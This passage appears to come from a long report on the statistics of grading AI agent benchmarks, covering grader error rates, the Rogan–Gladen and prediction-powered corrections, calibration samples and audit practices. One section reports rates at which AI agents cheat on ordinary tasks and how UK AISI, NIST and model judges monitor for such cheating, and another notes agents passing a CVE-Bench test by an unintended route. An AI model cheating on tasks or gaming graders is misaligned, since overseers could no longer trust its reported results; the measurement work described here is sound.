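Near a perfect score, the same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and the grader wrongly fails 1% of those and correctly fails 90% of the incorrect ones. It records 99 false fails and 90 true fails, so more than half of the recorded failures are grading errors. In this range, sensitivity matters most and false passes have little effect.

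Defective tasks make the problem worse because they remain as agents improve. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks reject all reasonable solutions, an agent that solves everything else scores about 97%, and all its failures are on defective tasks. The high defect rate among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing is a milder example.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model failed 144 of the public tasks, fewer than the 200 or more that OpenAI judged to be broken. In principle, all of those failures could be on broken tasks, though the real share is probably lower. On the repaired version, a score of 99.4% leaves four failed tasks out of 642, few enough for a person to examine each one.

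When several strong models fail the same task, it can be a sign of a faulty check, as it was in ReviveBench. Scattered failures point more to the agents. Three versions of GPT-5.6 failed different sets of that benchmark's test circuits, with only two circuits common to all three. Liu, Dai and colleagues treat such patterns as a reason to inspect both the programs and the benchmark, not as proof of a cause.

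### A cheating rate of 0.8%

The same calculations apply to any rare event that a program or a model has to detect. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, cheating in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. A false positive here is an honest run that the detector flags as cheating.

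The tracker's front page does not give the number of runs or the method of detection, and both affect how to read the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The published rates allow an estimate of the number of runs. They also include 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. If every model had the same number of runs in every scenario, the smallest number that fits all five rates is 29 per scenario, or 725 per model. This is only an inference, and it would fail if Gray Swan had discarded some runs or used different numbers for different scenarios.

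| Runs per scenario | Cheating runs detected | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 250 | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| 29 | 6 of 725 | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 20 of 2,500 | 0.5% to 1.2% |

These intervals treat the runs as independent, which they may not be. An average of 0.8% could mean the agent cheats occasionally in many scenarios, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second pattern would suggest a specific weakness, and a different choice of scenarios could then have changed the average considerably.

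If each model had 725 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated 6 times and Claude Fable 5.2 about 30 times, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol would be only two runs. Gray Swan would need about 16,000 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.8% and 1.1%.

Detection errors could matter as much as chance. If the detector flagged 0.5% of honest runs, these false alarms would account for more than half of the 0.8%. If it made no false alarms but caught only half of the cheating, the true rate would be 1.6%. A false alarm rate of 0.5% would barely change the measured rate for a model that cheats in 50% of runs.

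The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in the records of agents' reasoning and actions. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified. UK AISI presents its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. However, a detected rate is a lower bound only if there are fewer false alarms than missed cases, and at a rate of 0.8%, even a very good monitor might not meet that condition.

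The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported. If their judgments are right, this removes the false alarms and leaves missed cases as the only errors, which better justifies calling the result a lower bound. The check also takes little work when the rate is low, since a rate of 0.8% across 725 runs would mean reading only six.

When several model judges look for cheating, how often they disagree does not directly measure how often they are wrong. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave agents working on ProgramBench internet access but did not allow them to look up the source code. Nine judges then read each run. For three of the four models, the majority found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, and the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that reliable detection remains elusive.

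But nine judges would disagree that often even if each independently made a mistake on only 5.5% to 9% of tasks, and the majority would then almost always be right. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority is probably less reliable than that, though the disagreement rate alone isn't enough to work out how much less.

According to TechRadar, Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating in each run, independently of the others, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest runs has a 39% chance of flagging at least one run in 100 even if the agent never cheats.

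## Correcting a success rate for known grading errors

Evaluators who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the observed-rate formula for the true success rate:

estimated true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. The numerator is the observed pass rate minus the false pass rate. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the pass rate of correct attempts minus that of incorrect attempts. If J is zero, the grader passes correct and incorrect attempts equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula then fails because the verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

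The agent that passed 7 of 452 trials has an observed rate of 1.55%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is (0.0155 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.6%. The corrected rate changes greatly with the specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 99.5% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 98% | −0.5% |
| 95% | −4.1% |

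Sensitivity matters much less here. At a specificity of 99%, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 100% lowers the estimate only from 0.8% to 0.6%.

### What a negative estimate means

A true success rate can't be negative. The estimate of −0.5% falls below zero because the agent's seven passes are fewer than the about nine false passes expected at a specificity of 98%. This may be chance, since an agent that solved nothing would get seven or fewer false passes about a third of the time. The specificity on these trials may also be slightly higher than 98%.

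Chance does not plausibly explain the −4.1%. A verifier with a specificity of 95% would pass so few attempts only about one time in 10,000, so the assumed specificity must be wrong. Edwards and colleagues note that this can happen when researchers measure error rates on a different sample from the one they want to correct.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. Both −0.5% and −4.1% then become 0%, so readers can't tell an estimate that is negative by chance from one that is negative because an assumption was wrong. They may also take the 0% as evidence that the agent cannot solve any of the tasks. Replacing negative estimates also biases averages upward. If many agents with no ability each ran 452 trials under a verifier with a specificity of 98%, their corrected rates would average zero, but replacing the negative rates with zero would raise the average to about 0.3%.

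*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to classify whether pairs of comments from different reviewers are similar. It sets the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever GPT-5.4 labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. This threshold is GPT-5.4's estimated false positive rate, based on 3 errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. An observed rate of 3% would therefore be corrected to zero, although the true false positive rate could be well below 3%.

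### Why a few labels are not enough

Evaluators usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of attempts that both the grader and a trusted reviewer have judged. In a letter about COVID-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common use of the Rogan–Gladen estimator for treating these two rates as known. The estimate's variance should include all three sources of uncertainty:

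variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J².

Here *p* is the observed pass rate in *n* trials, *θ* is the corrected rate, and Sp and Se are specificity and sensitivity. The calibration sample contains *m*₀ incorrect and *m*₁ correct attempts. When the success rate is small, *θ*² is almost zero and (1 − *θ*)² is almost one, so uncertainty about sensitivity has little effect, while uncertainty about specificity has almost its full effect.

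Suppose the 99% specificity in the example comes from 100 incorrect attempts, of which the verifier passed one. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 1.3 percentage points, twice what it would be if the specificity were known exactly. The 95% interval around 0.6% runs from about −1.9% to 3.1%. Even with unlimited trials, we would need about 1,250 labelled incorrect attempts to estimate specificity precisely enough for the interval to exclude zero.

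Labels on incorrect attempts are therefore more useful here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing a labelling budget between incorrect and correct attempts. In this example, the rule gives about 20 incorrect attempts for each correct one, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 53. The rule's ratio is lower because it uses the observed pass rate in place of the true rate, and false passes inflate the observed rate here.

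The medical example in Edwards and colleagues' paper shows how much a corrected rate can depend on one label. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%). In a separate validation study, the test had given one false positive among 32 people without HIV, a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. With no false positives among them, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%.

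Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had the same problem measuring how often four language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. A model judge checked each title, and Ravikumar labelled 201 of the titles by hand. On the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of each model's recommendations as missing from the catalogue. Correcting for the judge's errors put three of the four rates below zero. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result and attributed the failure to the estimate of specificity, which was based on the only three labelled MovieLens titles that were missing from the catalogue.

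The other 40 labels were also too few to estimate the judge's false alarm rate precisely. The published counts imply that the judge made one mistake on MovieLens, rejecting a film that was in the catalogue. One mistake in 40 is a false alarm rate of 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 13%. Three of the models had raw rates below 2.5% (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%).

The same number of labels can be enough when the rate is higher. *SALUS* (2026) uses several AI agents to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks that ask models to write database queries. Its developers labelled 200 random tasks by hand from each benchmark version and used the labels to correct the agents' error rate. For one version of the benchmark BIRD, the corrected error rate is 39%, with an interval from 33% to 45%. An uncertainty of 6 points is acceptable for a rate of 39% but would be too large for a rate of 1.5%. Even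 here, the correction reduces the uncertainty only slightly, since the 200 labels alone would have given about 7 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers label a small random sample of the trials, and the grader judges those and many more. The estimate is

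PPI estimate = grader's pass rate on the other trials − (grader's pass rate − reviewers' pass rate on the labelled trials).

If the grader's pass rate on the labelled trials is 3 points higher than the reviewers', PPI subtracts 3 points from the score. A variant called PPI++ gives less weight to the grader's verdicts and more to the human labels when the verdicts predict the labels poorly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does better still. One reason is that Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies random error when the grader is poor. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

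They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two model answers. They used 10% of the votes as labels and two language models as judges. All three methods' intervals contained the true win rate at least about as often as intended, but their widths were very different.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
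| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

We can learn almost nothing about a win rate from an interval 76 points wide. The human labels alone, 41 to 49 per pair of models, would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing useful.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone in finite samples, although in large-sample theory it never should. PPI++ helps only if the grader's verdicts correlate strongly enough with the human labels, and the required correlation depends on the number of labels.

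Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. They assume the same number of labels for both methods and unlimited machine verdicts for the correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula gives these ranges:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
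| 99% | 1% to 99% |

A grader that is right 99% of the time therefore offers no advantage when the success rate is below about 1%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels at any win rate, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for statistical tests of whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low. In its simulations, 10,000 judge verdicts with a correction beat 100 human labels only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false positives.

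We can also apply the large-sample formulas to the example with 452 trials. Suppose the true rate is 0.6%, and reviewers label another 100 trials chosen at random.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.7 |
| 100 human labels alone | 0.8 |
| PPI | 1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.3 |

Every standard error is larger than the rate itself. The calculation is also optimistic, because more than half of such samples would contain no correct attempt, making it impossible to estimate the sensitivity. PPI can give negative estimates too. If reviewers instead label 50 of the original 452 trials and find one false pass, PPI subtracts 2 points from a score of about 1.5%.

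Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the variance by limiting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This introduces some bias if the range is wrong. In their tests, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they treated easy and hard cases separately. Those gains are too small to make an estimate useful when its standard error is twice as large as the estimate itself.

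### Error rates measured on other attempts

PPI needs calibration labels from the same population of trials as the score. Rogan–Gladen can also use labels from an agent with a different success rate, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose evaluators calibrate a verifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on an agent that solves half of its tasks. On that agent, false fails outnumber false passes, so the observed score is 4.5 points too low. If the evaluators then use PPI with the labels from that calibration to correct the score of an agent that really solves 1%, they add 4.5 points to its observed 1.9% and report 6.4%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 1%. Lee and colleagues show the same difference between the two methods in simulations where the calibration sample's success rate varies.

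However, sensitivity and specificity often change. In Ravikumar's study, the judge was wrong on 2% of the labelled titles from MovieLens, 8% of those from the business directory Yelp and 22% of those from Amazon's toy catalogue. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in specificity even within one benchmark. It used a model judge to decide whether agents had broken a task's limits, and counted a violation as the positive result. The judge's specificity was 65.4% against the majority labels of five annotators, and 90.5% on a new sample of runs from the main experiment, labelled by one expert.

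The first figure would have produced impossible negative rates for six of the eight agents. It implies that the judge wrongly flags 34.6% of compliant runs, but the judge had flagged a smaller share than that of the runs it reviewed for each of those six. Caldwell and colleagues used the second figure and presented the corrected results only as a sensitivity analysis.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers calibrate a judge once and use the result to compare two models. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered maths and biology questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

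| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was actually better than Qwen, but the correction with shared calibration made it look 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the difference. In maths, the difference in J between the models was not statistically significant, but the shared correction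 made the comparison worse than using the raw verdicts.

The bias from shared calibration grows in proportion to 1/J. Programmed verifiers often have a J near 0.9, so they magnify a mismatch only slightly, but at low success rates even a small mismatch causes too large an error. If a verifier's specificity is 99% for one agent and 98% for another, using the first figure for both raises the second agent's corrected rate by about 1.1 points, which is more than the entire corrected rate of 0.6% in the example. The evidence of copying on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that real differences between agents can be much larger.

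Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem when comparing prompts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and then received a follow-up prompt that was either neutral or applied pressure. An automatic scorer checked each response for unsupported claims. In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although the samples were too small to establish that the underlying rates differed.

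Crayton therefore checked one comparison directly, using the same 300 pairs of model and question under both prompts. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer. The increase was 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the check shows that the result depends on the grader but doesn't establish which grader was right.

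For a second comparison, Crayton tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt, using 48 labelled responses for each. The prompts differed by 11.3 points on the scorer's grades and by 7.0 on the reference labels. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton concludes that correction cannot replace labelling the same cases under both prompts.

### A reported rate of zero

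A correction is possible only if the grader's verdicts carry some information about the true outcomes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check was supposed to flag bad conversations, and people read the transcripts to find what it had missed. Here a positive result is a defect, so sensitivity is the share of defects that the check catches.

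In the first batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In the second, it flagged none of 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across all batches it caught about 18%, the "one in five" of the title. Many of the missed problems involved several turns, such as the agent failing to place an order after the customer confirmed it.

The low detection rate reflects the whole system more than the ability of the model judge inside it to detect errors. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but none of them caused a failure, because the software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge also had no category for mistakes about the order or its confirmation, and filed nearly all of them under "brand voice".

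When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, however many defects there are. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that a reported zero cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. If such data showed that the check catches 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would mean a true rate of at most about 15%. But if the check's sensitivity might be close to zero, as it seems to have been in the second batch, almost any true rate is consistent with zero flags.

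Zhang, Wang and Lei also calculate that if such a check flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate might be 29% to 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because they did not measure specificity and they measured sensitivity over recurring problems rather than conversations. The study covers one system, and its test conversations included many situations that the check handled badly.

A benchmark score of zero has the same weakness if the verifier might reject all correct work.

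### When to correct and when to read the passes

Correction is most useful when the success rate is well away from 0% and 100%, the grader is accurate, and evaluators have a few hundred labeled trials from the same agent and tasks. Rogan–Gladen is suitable when the calibration sample has a different success rate from the trials being evaluated, if there is good evidence that the grader's error rates are the same in both. PPI++ is usually better when reviewers can label a random sample of the trials being evaluated.

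When only a few attempts pass, reading all of them is easier and more reliable than estimating the specificity. In the example, reviewers would read seven attempts instead of labeling the 1,250 or more needed for a good enough estimate. If three of the seven are correct, the confirmed success rate is 3/452, or 0.7%, with no assumption about specificity. Dividing this rate by the sensitivity accounts for correct attempts that the verifier failed. Even with a sensitivity of 50%, the estimate rises only to 1.3%.

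When there are too many passes to read, a random sample works well. Suppose an agent passes 700 of 45,200 trials, again 1.55%, and reviewers find that 36 of 100 sampled passes are correct. If the verifier's sensitivity is 90%, the estimated success rate is about 0.6%, with a range from 0.5% to 0.8% due to uncertainty about the share of correct passes. Reaching the same precision by estimating the specificity would take roughly 17,000 labelled incorrect attempts, because the verifier would have rightly failed almost all of them.

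Evaluators cannot find false fails by reading passed attempts, so they still need evidence about the verifier's sensitivity. They can get it by reviewing a sample of failed attempts or by running the verifier on new correct solutions. Reviewers may also disagree about a pass. With one disputed case among the three confirmed passes, the confirmed rate would be 0.7% if they accepted it and 0.4% if they rejected it.

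## What should be published beside the raw counts

A reader cannot tell from a score such as 7 passes in 452 trials whether anyone tested the verifier or read the seven passes. An evaluator can do a few checks, some before any agent runs and some afterwards, and publish the results next to the score.

### Checks before any agent runs

| Check | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | a verifier or environment that rejects everything | rejection of other correct solutions |
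| An empty attempt fails | a verifier that passes an agent that did nothing | acceptance of wrong work |
| Known-wrong solutions fail | gaps that match the chosen mistakes | gaps that nobody thought of |
| Different correct solutions pass | requirements missing from the prompt | arbitrary requirements that every solution happened to meet |
| Repeated grading gives the same verdict | unstable tests | errors that recur every time |

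The reference and empty checks are cheap enough to run on every task. June Kim ran DeepSWE's reference solutions for less than a dollar. Evaluators should repeat these checks before each evaluation, because a task that worked at release can break later. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning reference solutions could have exposed the broken tasks, but OSWorld had no program that could solve all its tasks.

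Known-wrong solutions used to test a verifier should resemble mistakes that agents make, such as a patch that handles only the example in the prompt. The share of these solutions that the verifier accepts can differ from its false pass rate on agents' work, because agents may make those mistakes more or less often than they appear in the evaluator's set.

Collecting different correct solutions takes the most work. Someone who has seen only the prompt has to write them, as a second engineer did for SWE-Bench Pro V2. An extra solution reveals an arbitrary requirement in the tests only if it differs from the reference solution on that point, so this check can miss unfair tests.

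Repeated grading needs many runs to reveal occasional errors. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict on a solution 5% of the time, ten runs will all agree about 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong verdict.

Before any agent runs, the evaluator should repair or remove tasks that fail these checks. Removing them after seeing the scores would let the evaluator choose the tasks that suit a particular model.

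### What a control on five tasks can establish

Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, ran reference and empty controls on five coding tasks graded the same way as SWE-bench. All five reference patches passed and all five empty attempts failed.

This result shows that the grading software can apply a patch, run the tests and return either a pass or a fail. The check would probably also have exposed a fault in the shared setup, such as the missing Docker extension that made all 113 tasks fail in Kim's first run. But the result is weak evidence about individual tasks, because even if the five tasks were a random sample, the reference solution could fail on up to 45% of all tasks, at 95% confidence.

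Even on a thousand tasks, these two controls would leave much about a verifier's accuracy unknown. A verifier that passed every patch that edits the right file would satisfy both, and so would one that accepted only an exact copy of the reference.

Zhong and colleagues treat the controls as a test of the grading software, and they do not use their results on coding tasks as evidence that agents can fix bugs. They also report that their main results include 930 of 2,114 recorded runs, and that they excluded the other 1,184 for not meeting conditions such as having a complete record and a final verdict. Benchmark reports should likewise state how many runs they exclude and why, because dropping a few runs can noticeably change a small success rate.

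### Reading the passes and the fails

When an agent has only a few passes, reviewers should read all of them. They usually cannot read every fail, so they need a random sample. They should separately sample near misses, such as attempts that failed a single test, because wrongly failed work is likely to be concentrated there.

Suppose an agent has 445 fails, of which 25 are near misses, and the verifier was wrong about five of those 25. A random sample of 100 fails would miss all five more than a quarter of the time. Reading the 25 near misses would find all five with a quarter of the work. Reviewers still need a sample of the other fails, because a correct patch can fail every test if the tests require a name that the task doesn't state. To estimate the total number of wrong verdicts, they have to weight each group's error rate by the group's size.

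Reviewers should record a judgement before they see the verifier's verdict or the test output. They could infer the verdict if they were given only passes, so the evaluator should mix passes and fails. Adding some human solutions, as METR did, also shows how strict the reviewers are. Reviewers can then look at the test output, which may reveal a fault they missed. If they change their minds, the evaluator should publish both judgements.

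A second reviewer should settle cases where the first is unsure or disagrees with the verifier. The second reviewer should also read some of the cases where they agree, because the first reviewer and the verifier may make the same mistakes. If there are only seven passes, both reviewers can read all of them.

Reviewers need to treat every model the same way, including reading the same number of attempts and applying the same standard. A developer that looks for wrongly failed work only among its own model's attempts will raise that model's score and leave its competitors' scores unchanged.

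### A worked case from physics

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough review of this kind. The benchmark has 56 tasks that physicists wrote from their own research. An agent gets a short research brief and must submit numerical results and a paper. It passes only if a program accepts the numbers and a model judge finds that the essential criteria, called blockers, are met. No model configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 rollouts.

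Before accepting a task, an expert in a related field checked trial runs by strong agents for false passes and false fails. One common fault was a numerical tolerance so tight that a correct physical model failed.

After the first full evaluation, the contributors reviewed the 168 rollouts by GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Each wrote a report on the three attempts at their own task, explaining where and why the agent had failed. A central team of physicists then checked these reports against the agent's actions and files, and concluded that nine rollouts had wrongly been counted as failures, eight because of the design of the task and one because of the grading of the paper. In one case, the task required such a large grid that a correct calculation ended in a run-time error. In another, text recognition dropped a minus sign from a correct value in the agent's paper.

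| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | Passes in 168 rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| As first graded | 25 | 14.9% |
| With the nine verdicts reversed | 34 | 20.2% |
| After task repairs and reruns | 33 | 19.6% |

The nine rollouts are 6% of the 143 recorded failures, but counting them as passes raises the pass rate by more than a third. If all 25 original passes were correct, the graders' sensitivity was about 74%.

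A reference control could have found some of these errors earlier. The judge also graded the contributors' own papers or reports for 33 tasks, and their average score was 96.2%. You et al. take this to mean that the criteria agree well with expert work, but the average leaves out the blockers, which determine whether an agent passes. At least one blocker applied to the contributor's material on 19 tasks, and on three of those the material failed a blocker. One of the three is about optical tweezers, and the reviewers labelled all three of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at it as false fails. A failed reference is only a warning, though, since the original paper may not address exactly the same question, and on another of the three tasks the agent passed every time.

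You et al. do not report hiding the verdicts from the reviewers, and contributors were told to explain failures. The review reversed none of the 25 passes, so the 20.2% figure depends on all of them being correct.

The contributors also reviewed only one configuration. In the first round, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 of the 166 rollouts for which figures are available (22.3%). Comparing this with GPT-6 Astra's corrected rate would have reduced the gap from 7 percentage points to 2, although nobody had looked for wrongly failed attempts by Claude. You et al. avoided this problem on their leaderboard by repairing the tasks and then rerunning or regrading the affected rollouts. However, they found the faults mainly through one model's failures, so faults that affect only other models may remain.

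The choice of judge also affects the counts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the main results. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the first-round rollouts, it passed 26 of GPT-6 Astra's instead of 25, but 44 of its own instead of 37. Either Claude is too lenient with its own work or GPT-5.6 Sol is too strict with it, and readers can't tell which from these counts. Publishing both sets would let them see how much the results depend on the judge.

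The intervals in the main results treat all 168 rollouts as independent. For GPT-6 Astra's 19.6%, the 95% interval runs from 13.6% to 25.6%. An appendix gives wider intervals that allow for correlation between the three attempts at each task, and Astra's runs from 11.3% to 28.6%.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on flaws they had found in existing benchmarks. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The items on outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades attempts.

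| Grading method | What the benchmark's developers should ensure |
|---|---|
| Text matching | equivalent wording passes; negated answers, guesses and lists of every possible answer fail |
| Model judge | there is evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and agents cannot easily manipulate it |
| Unit tests | someone has verified the tests and measured their quality, for example by how much code they run |
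| Random test inputs | they include edge cases and different data types and layouts, and they affect the output |
| End-to-end tests | they cover every relevant part of the program and give stable results |
| Comparison of final states | the reference includes every successful state, and the check also notices unwanted changes |

Under the 13 reporting items, developers should release data and grading software, guard against leaked answers, and state which ability the benchmark measures. They should also describe known flaws, estimate how those flaws affect scores, report statistical uncertainty, and include results for people and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in 2025, none met all 13 items. Only MLE-bench reported statistical uncertainty, and only GAIA reported results for a trivial agent, a search engine.

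Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, which some of the same researchers had helped build, led to two repairs. One corrected the faulty check of the database log and removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points. The other involved an attack in which the agent was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this test in every trial run, which led the researchers to discover that an agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%.

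A benchmark can meet an item on the checklist and still grade badly. SWE-bench Verified received the point for verified test cases, although later audits found many tests that were too strict or too weak. The checklist also does not require anyone to read the runs counted as passes in a reported score.

The example report that comes with the checklist has a flaw that matters most at low success rates. It estimates that 11.65% of the reference queries in BIRD, a database-query benchmark, are wrong, then assumes that the same share of each agent's passes and of its fails is wrong. For the model T5-Base, which scored 6.3%, this gives an interval of 14.6% to 18.4% for the true success rate, entirely above the recorded score. An agent that did nothing and scored 0% would get an estimated true success rate of 11.65%, even though an empty answer is wrong whether or not the reference query is correct.

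The assumption also affects high scores, lowering the leading system's 74.9% to about 69%. If 11.65% were instead the error rate on both correct and incorrect attempts, the Rogan–Gladen formula would raise the same score to about 82%. A report that adjusts scores therefore has to state which error rate it measured.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated interface details the tests require, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

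The proposal covers companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but according to Ganhotra it disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how it had vetted the tasks. Outsiders cannot run even a reference check on such a benchmark, so the developer's own checks are the only evidence that the grading works.

Ganhotra focuses mainly on tasks rather than individual attempts. A leaderboard could meet all these conditions even if nobody had read the seven passes in the example. The trail should therefore also include the reviewers' verdicts on the attempts they read.

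### Cost, hidden tests and reviewers' discretion

Reviews take a lot of expert time. Contributors to FrontierPhysics reviewed 168 of 4,364 rollouts, or about 4%. You et al. did not extend their review to runs with several cooperating agents, because the records are hard to read. But when the success rate is very low, there are few passes to read, and the controls take little effort.

Software can also help reviewers decide where to look. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) present an agent that inspects tasks for faults such as hidden dependencies, gaps in the prompt and limited grading logic. They argue that human annotators cannot reliably catch such faults. An automated auditor will miss some too, so people should also read a random sample of the tasks it does not flag. OpenAI's reviews of SWE-Bench Pro did not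 include such a sample.

Publishing detailed reasons for each verdict can reveal what hidden tests check, and later models may be trained on that information. This matters little for SWE-bench, whose tests are already public. For other benchmarks, evaluators can publish the counts, the methods and the types of error without releasing the tests. You et al. describe the tests for one example task and give their tolerances, but withhold the reference values. An outside reviewer could also inspect the private material and publish only the findings, though readers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the benchmark's developer.

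The last objection is that reviewers can use their discretion to favour a model, or can disagree with each other. Evaluators can limit this by writing down the standard before anyone reads an attempt, hiding the model's name, and publishing a reason for every reversed verdict. If they also publish the raw count, readers can undo any reversal they disagree with. Automatic scores also depend on judgement, since someone decided what the tests would require.

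### A model report for seven passes

The following report is for the hypothetical agent that passed 7 of 452 trials. All its numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
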